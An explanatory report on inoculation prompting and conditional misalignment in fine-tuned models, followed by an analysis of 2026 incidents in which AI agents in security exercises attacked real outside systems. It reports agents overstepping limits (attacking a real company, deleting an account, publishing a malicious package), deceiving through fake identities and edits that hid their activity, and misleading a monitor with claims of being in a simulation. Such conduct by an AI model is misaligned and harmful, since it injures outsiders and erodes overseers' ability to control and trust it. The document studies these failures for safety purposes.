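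One dataset mixed 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography with 3,000 ordinary ones. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same unusual formatting as those 90 answers. Dubiński and colleagues tried to prevent this by training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten training runs, the resulting model almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time when the inoculation prompt was restored. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some of these nine models but made others call themselves Hitler up to 90% of the time. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often led the models to claim to be Hitler.

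This last prompt forbids the behaviour it triggers. If the models had learned a permission to adopt odd characters when told to, a ban would have suppressed the behaviour. They seem to have learned to react to certain words, regardless of what the sentence means. A different inoculation prompt worked better. When the researchers used one about answering personal questions as a famous person of the 20th century might, only very similar prompts brought back the Hitler persona.

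*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a more sceptical explanation from Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke. A prompt that stays the same throughout training can make any new habit depend on it, including habits it does not mention. Some of inoculation's apparent success may therefore come from testing the model with a different prompt. This can't explain all of the success, because irrelevant prompts worked much worse than relevant ones in both of the original studies. But a test without the inoculation prompt can still overstate how much the method has removed, and MacDiarmid and colleagues' figure of 75 to 90% comes from such tests.

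Anthropic's training differs from these experiments in ways that probably help. One is that reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from its own answers. To imitate this, Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B answer trivia questions wrongly on request, then trained GPT-4.1 on one set of answers or the other. When the researchers included the original request again, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time if it had learned from its own answers and 21.6% if it had learned from Qwen's. After training on its own answers, it showed no misalignment with harmless or opposite versions of the request. But when the researchers tested other models, learning from their own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

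Anthropic's models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on wrong trivia answers together with the reasoning behind them, and misalignment under the original request fell from 18.4% to 3.1%. The reasoning itself accounts for only part of the drop, because the rate was 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning and kept the answers that followed it. Reasoning plausibly helps because, when a trace includes the fact that the user wants a wrong answer, the example contains the reason for the behaviour and the model has less need to find another explanation.

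According to *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), inoculating only part of the training data and including examples of good behaviour narrows the range of prompts that bring the bad behaviour back. Like the example of the doctor whom the records office turned away, these clean examples show where the permission stops.

### Teaching the permission beforehand

An inoculation prompt has to fit into a few sentences, and the developer has to control the training in which it appears. It would be useful if a model could learn in advance what a permission covers, and if those limits still held after later training. Jose and Stastny tried this with about 56,000 artificial documents describing reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws in their tests.

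The model seemed to accept the idea. It spoke well of reward hacking, approved of its own cheating more than before and maintained this view in debates. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never read the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 over four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The same permission had worked when it appeared in the training prompt. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing link between cheating and bad character instead of breaking it. Whatever the reason, a model's ability to state and defend a permission is poor evidence of how it will generalise from later training.

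O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to avoid old associations by inventing a new token. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and a new one has no meaning until training gives it one. The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers took a base model from Nvidia with 120 billion parameters and added a token that stood for a special "quarantine" mode.
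2. They trained it on documents about AI systems that behave badly in this mode, for research purposes, and normally outside it.
3. They taught the model to hold conversations, without mentioning the mode.
4. They fine-tuned it on dangerous financial, medical and sports advice, with system prompts that contained the token.

They then tested the model without the token. On new questions about money, health and sport, its rate of misaligned answers was 0.21, compared with 0.49 for a model that had not read the documents. On other tests, the rates were 0.17 and 0.41. The model also kept harmless habits from the same training data, such as answering in German, so it had not ignored everything it learned in quarantine mode.

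The boundary leaked, however. The researchers replaced the normal prompt, "You are an AI assistant", with versions that named a mode in ordinary English:

| Ending added to the prompt | Money, health and sport | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| "in sandbox mode" | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| "in simulation mode" | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| "in quarantine mode" | 0.51 | 0.37 |

None of these prompts contained the invented token, and they had made no difference before the fine-tuning on dangerous advice. With the word "quarantine", the model did slightly worse on money, health and sport than the model without the documents did under a normal prompt. All three endings share the form "in … mode", so it is hard to tell how much of this comes from the meaning of the words. Testing a prompt such as "You are an AI assistant in holiday mode" would help separate the effect of meaning from that of form.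 In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, prompts stating that the model was not in the mode often triggered the behaviour too.

A distinctive context reduces misalignment by itself, but the stated permission seems to add to the effect. O'Brien and colleagues also wrote sets of documents that gave the mode a harmless meaning, such as that the AI relates every question to baking. These reduced misalignment by an average of about 9 percentage points on the tests about money, health and sport, and 13 on the other tests. The documents about unsafe behaviour reduced it by about 32 and 20 points respectively.

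Ordinary inoculation prompts did better than the token on the money, health and sport tests and about as well on the others. The token worked less reliably in a smaller and a larger model, and using six times as many documents gave worse results. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models may learn the bad behaviour in such documents more easily than the condition attached to it. A hospital that trained an agent on thousands of stories about emergency access to sealed files might have the same problem.

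### From contexts to roles

None of these experiments tested a permission that depends on a role, such as one that a ward doctor has and a porter lacks. The prompts put the model in a setting, such as a lesson or a quarantine, or described what kind of assistant it was.

The closest evidence comes from a small experiment by Tan and colleagues. They trained a model to answer in Spanish after the prompt "You are Bob" and in capitals after "You are Alice". They then trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish. Including "You are Bob" in this second round kept the Spanish from spreading about as well as a direct instruction to speak it, although "You are Alice" did less to contain the capitals. A name, and presumably a job title, can therefore carry an expectation that the model learned earlier. But Bob is an individual, and the experiment did not test whether the expectation would pass to someone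 who took over his job.

The findings about cues probably apply to roles, because a model usually learns about a role from text. If a system prompt says that the user is a treating doctor, training can tie the permission to that wording, as it did with mentions of a class. The findings are much weaker evidence about authority. Inoculation works by making a behaviour expected, and a description can do that as well as a permission can. For example, "You are a malicious, evil assistant" makes bad behaviour expected without permitting anything. A warrant, by contrast, makes a search lawful whether or not anyone expected it.

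Unlike a hospital, developers who use inoculation want the behaviour to disappear and don't plan to use the prompt again. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) therefore tests further training that teaches the model to answer normally even when the inoculation prompt returns. This is sensible when the unwanted behaviour is writing insecure code. But a hospital needs its agent to open the sealed file whenever the right doctor asks, and the same training would make the agent refuse that doctor.

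Conditional misalignment differs from human roles most in how much it changes. A surgeon may cut people open in the operating theatre, but this does not make her lie to them or give them bad financial advice. When a cue sets off conditional misalignment, the model's answers get worse on many subjects at once. Anyone testing a role-dependent permission should therefore check other acts in the same role, for instance whether an agent that opens the file for a ward doctor has become more willing to alter it for her.

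Varying the role and the likely cues separately would also help. If an agent might confuse treating doctors with people who write in clinical shorthand, its training examples should include doctors who write plainly and strangers who use shorthand. One refusal to a stranger who uses shorthand is evidence against the shorthand rule, just as the refusal on the ward was evidence against the wider readings. But developers can only do this for cues they have thought of, and few people would have guessed that an order never to adopt unexpected characters could produce a Hitler persona.

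## When AI agents exceeded a tester's permission

A security tester may attack only the systems that a client has agreed to. In 2026, AI agents attacked computers and people outside the security exercises they were working on. Most of these exercises were capture-the-flag games, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag.

Suppose a company hires a man to test the locks at 12 High Street, and he breaks into number 14. He may have misread the number, which is a mistake about the facts. He may know it is number 14 but think his contract covers the whole street, which is a mistake about scope. Or he may know he has no permission for number 14 and not care. A notice on the door with the number and the words "no testing here" should stop a man who has made either mistake, but not one who doesn't care.

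In a similar test of the models, investigators cut off the record of a run before a harmful act, changed the information in it and let the model continue. If a model acts differently once the limit is stated clearly, it probably had not known that it was crossing the limit. Otherwise, ignorance was probably not the reason for the act.

### Told there was no internet

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which versions of Claude got into real outside systems. In each exercise, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts of what its models wrote and did, and found no other case as serious.

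When Anthropic first described three of the incidents in July, it thought they were closer to operational failures, because Claude had regularly called the internet a simulation. By September, Anthropic had decided it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote. The two faults it now identified were biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions, and recklessness, a willingness to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

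### The company with the same name

Claude Opus 4.7 came closest to a plain mistake about scope. It had to find a user's name in the chat application of a fictional company. When it couldn't find the name in the practice system, it found a real company with a nearly identical name and attacked that company instead. This happened in four separate runs. In the worst run, the model downloaded the company's user data and deleted an account.

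When researchers interrupted the replayed run to ask, the model answered 89% of the time that the company was real. But 75% of the time it also said that it was authorised to access the company's system, usually on the grounds that the company had probably made an arrangement with the organisers.

In replays, the model acted against the company's system 69% of the time. Adding a record showing the company was years old made almost no difference (67%), presumably because the model already accepted that the company was real. Adding a notice from the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of the remaining cases the model only read from the system. A direct message that access was prohibited cut the rate to zero.

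The mistake was still careless. When researchers asked the model to divide its confidence between several explanations, it gave an average probability of 25% to the company having nothing to do with the exercise. A one in four chance of attacking an uninvolved company was reason enough not to attack. Unlike the Coalfire testers, the model also had no document that even appeared to authorise what it did. Only 1.5% of replays contained reasoning that questioned who owned the system or who had authorised the attack. Yet when researchers asked who exactly had given permission, the model answered every time that its actions were not permitted.

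An early version of Opus 4.6 was wrong about whose machines it was attacking. It accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command did not work, so it tried seven more times. It also got into a third party's machine and read one person's private information. When researchers asked about the machines, it said 79% of the time that they were built for the exercise, and the rest of the time that they were real systems taking part in it. This looks mainly like a factual mistake, but Anthropic has not studied the incident as closely as the others.

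### A replica of the whole internet

An unreleased research model came across the public internet while searching for its target, which had shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model did test whether its surroundings were real, but wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica. It then attacked neighbouring systems, which it took for other players' targets, and got into one. Eventually it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

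This suggests that the model respected the limit, but when researchers restarted it from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped when they replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, and always stopped when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the company was real. The model seems to have respected the limit once it was certain that the company was real, but to have needed very strong evidence to become certain.

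A police officer who arrests the wrong woman may have had good evidence against her, but most of this model's evidence pointed against its conclusion. Researchers showed each piece separately to another copy of the model, which judged that 66% pointed to the real internet. The model had interpreted only 31% that way during the run.

The model seems to have been wrong about the scope of its permission as well as about the facts. It inferred that its neighbours were in scope because they belonged to the exercise, but permission to attack one's own target does not obviously cover other players' targets. The attack might therefore have been out of bounds even if the replica had existed.

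### Proceeding regardless

Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5. To solve its exercise, the model published a malicious package in a public repository from which programmers install software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies checking whether new packages were dangerous. One system exposed login details, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

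Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. At one point it noticed signs that the repository was real. It wrote that publishing the package in the real repository would be a real-world attack and not okay, then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. It therefore understood the limit. Believing that the repository was real would have kept it within that limit, but it is uncertain whether it really believed this.

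There are several reasons to doubt this:

- **The same evidence looked different out of context.** Separate copies of Mythos 5 judged 79% of the outputs from the run to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly said so about only 1%.
- **Its answers changed after it had chosen a plan.** Shortly after it decided to publish the package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers to researchers. Later in the run, this fell to around 15% and then almost to zero, although the evidence had grown.
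- **Privacy affected its answers.** It admitted possible harm 27% of the time if researchers described the question as private, and 13% otherwise.
- **Its conduct did not follow what it said.** Just before it committed to the plan, stronger evidence of a real system raised how often it said that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It continued to act outside the exercise about 45% of the time in both cases.

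The last result matters most, because a belief that can change so much without changing the conduct probably doesn't drive it. Anthropic also used tools meant to read a model's internal activity and found some signs of doubts that the model had not expressed, but it considers this evidence inconclusive.

Explicit statements about the exercise did change Mythos 5's behavior to some extent. When researchers added an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet, it never published the package by its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it. A reminder of the exercise's scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but 40% of the time when the model had taken three more steps since.

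Of the three kinds of error, disregard for a known limit best fits these results, with the supposed simulation serving partly as a rationalisation. Mythos 5 knew the limit and could apply it, but the limit lost its influence as the model went on working.

### The maintainer who was not part of the exercise

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Unlike Anthropic, AISI had connected the models to the internet on purpose. It had also switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking.

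In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), the model apparently chose the project because it mistakenly believed the project was connected to the exercise. AISI was uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

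Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) also describes severe overreach. Dishonesty and overreach are separate wrongs, since a tester can exceed his permission without lying to anyone, and a client can hire testers to lie to its own staff. The fake identities therefore don't show that Mythos 5 knew the maintainer was real, because it might also have lied to a character in an exercise.

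### Correcting the facts

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI with replays. An agent on a long task periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. The model then continued its task in a simulation.

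The clarifications gave facts that made the attack wrong, but they did not lower the attack rate. With about four of them, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every replay. An explicit ban worked much better. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

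In Anthropic's replays, one unambiguous statement stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its package by the original route. Timing may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the latest output, before the model had committed to the plan, while AISI put its clarifications in a summary of an attack already in progress. This would fit with Anthropic's reminders losing their effect after a few steps.

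Mythos 5 gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all in favor of that conclusion. For example, the model took the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such files.

Mythos 5 also argued that the maintainer could not be an outsider, because no proper exercise would authorise an attack on one. But a rule against attacking outsiders is a reason to check whether somebody is one. Mythos 5 instead assumed that its plan was allowed and inferred that the maintainer must be part of the exercise. Ann would make the same mistake in the warrant example if she reasoned that she may search only with a valid warrant, that she is about to search, and that her warrant must therefore be valid.

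Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning. Motivated reasoning blurs the distinction between not knowing a limit and ignoring it, because a model's own reasoning can leave it unaware of the limit. Similarly, criminal courts often treat people who deliberately avoid learning an inconvenient fact as if they had known it. That seems roughly the right way to judge Mythos 5's conduct, although nobody has shown that it misled itself deliberately.

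Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Six of the seven models the researchers compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

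### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Also in July, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated their conduct in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The kind of error the agents made depends partly on their goals.

If the agents mainly wanted to learn how the evaluators would score them, that motive would fit disregard for a limit better than a mistake about the facts. A student who breaks into the examiners' office to read the marking scheme knows it isn't the exam hall. The agents might still have been mistaken about scope, if they thought that finding out about the scoring was a fair way to do the task. To settle that, we would also need to know whether they thought they were allowed to get this information.

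Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the incident, in which the only way to get the flag was to attack a simulated Hugging Face. None of the eight ordinary Claude models it tested did so. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to be more willing to cheat on its tasks attacked it in 38% of runs. Training that rewards cheating may therefore make such attacks more likely, but this does not show why OpenAI's agents behaved as they did.

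### Pressure, missing safeguards and belief in a test

One rival explanation is that the tasks pushed the models into exceeding their permission. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that there was no solution within the rules, and Anthropic's research model had lost its target. Pressure clearly mattered, because when Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a penalty-free way to end the task, the model took it every time within four steps of finding that its target was gone. Offering a way out seems a sensible precaution that takes little effort.

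But pressure only partly explains this behavior. In some of AISI's runs, the agent exceeded its permission even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. Models also respond to the same pressure very differently. Anthropic gave several models tasks they could not complete without testing or crossing a boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, never did.

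Another explanation is that the testers had switched off the safeguards. Anthropic found that its usual filters against hacking would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely, but the instructions for the exercise would have triggered them before any model had done anything wrong. Such filters block permitted and forbidden attacks alike, so a model cannot learn the difference from them. Switching them off made the forbidden attacks possible but did not permit them, just as a working login does not permit a doctor to read her neighbour's record.

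A monitor that reviews an agent's actions afterwards might be better at telling permitted actions from forbidden ones, but Mythos 5's reasoning could mislead it. In the package incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it classified them as allowed based on the model's claims about a simulation. When researchers showed the monitor only the actions, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

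The best rival explanation is that the models believed they were in a test. They had some reason to, since Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, and much of their training takes place in simulations. In simulated exercises based on these incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, but never while writing that both the systems and the people were real. The belief explains much of what the research model did. It does not explain the conduct of Opus 4.7, which knew that its target was real, and it explains Mythos 5's conduct poorly, because correcting the belief often did not change what the model did.

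Newer Claude models did better in AISI's simulations, which placed each model in 100 scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. The rate rose in newer OpenAI models, from none for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. But Astra correctly wrote in 89% of runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so its rate is hard to interpret.

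The improvement in Claude may also be smaller than it looks. In Anthropic's simulations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did something severely harmful in about a third of runs, though Anthropic counted more kinds of act than AISI did, including faking an identity, and used software designed to provoke bad behaviour. In AISI's simulations, the newer Claude models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, which may be partly why they behaved well.

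When Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did not complete an attack, it mostly reasoned that the attack was out of scope or harmful, whereas Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. A model that stops only because of a practical obstacle has not respected the limits of its permission, and may well try again once it can overcome the obstacle.

Training can apparently reduce this disregard. Anthropic had prepared some training tasks that contained a genuine obstacle and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left them out of the training of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it feared that they made the model lazy and because its employees found the version trained without them more usable. It now thinks that leaving them out was a mistake. In a later experiment, a version of Mythos 5 trained on more of these tasks averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst),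 compared with 4.1 for the released model.
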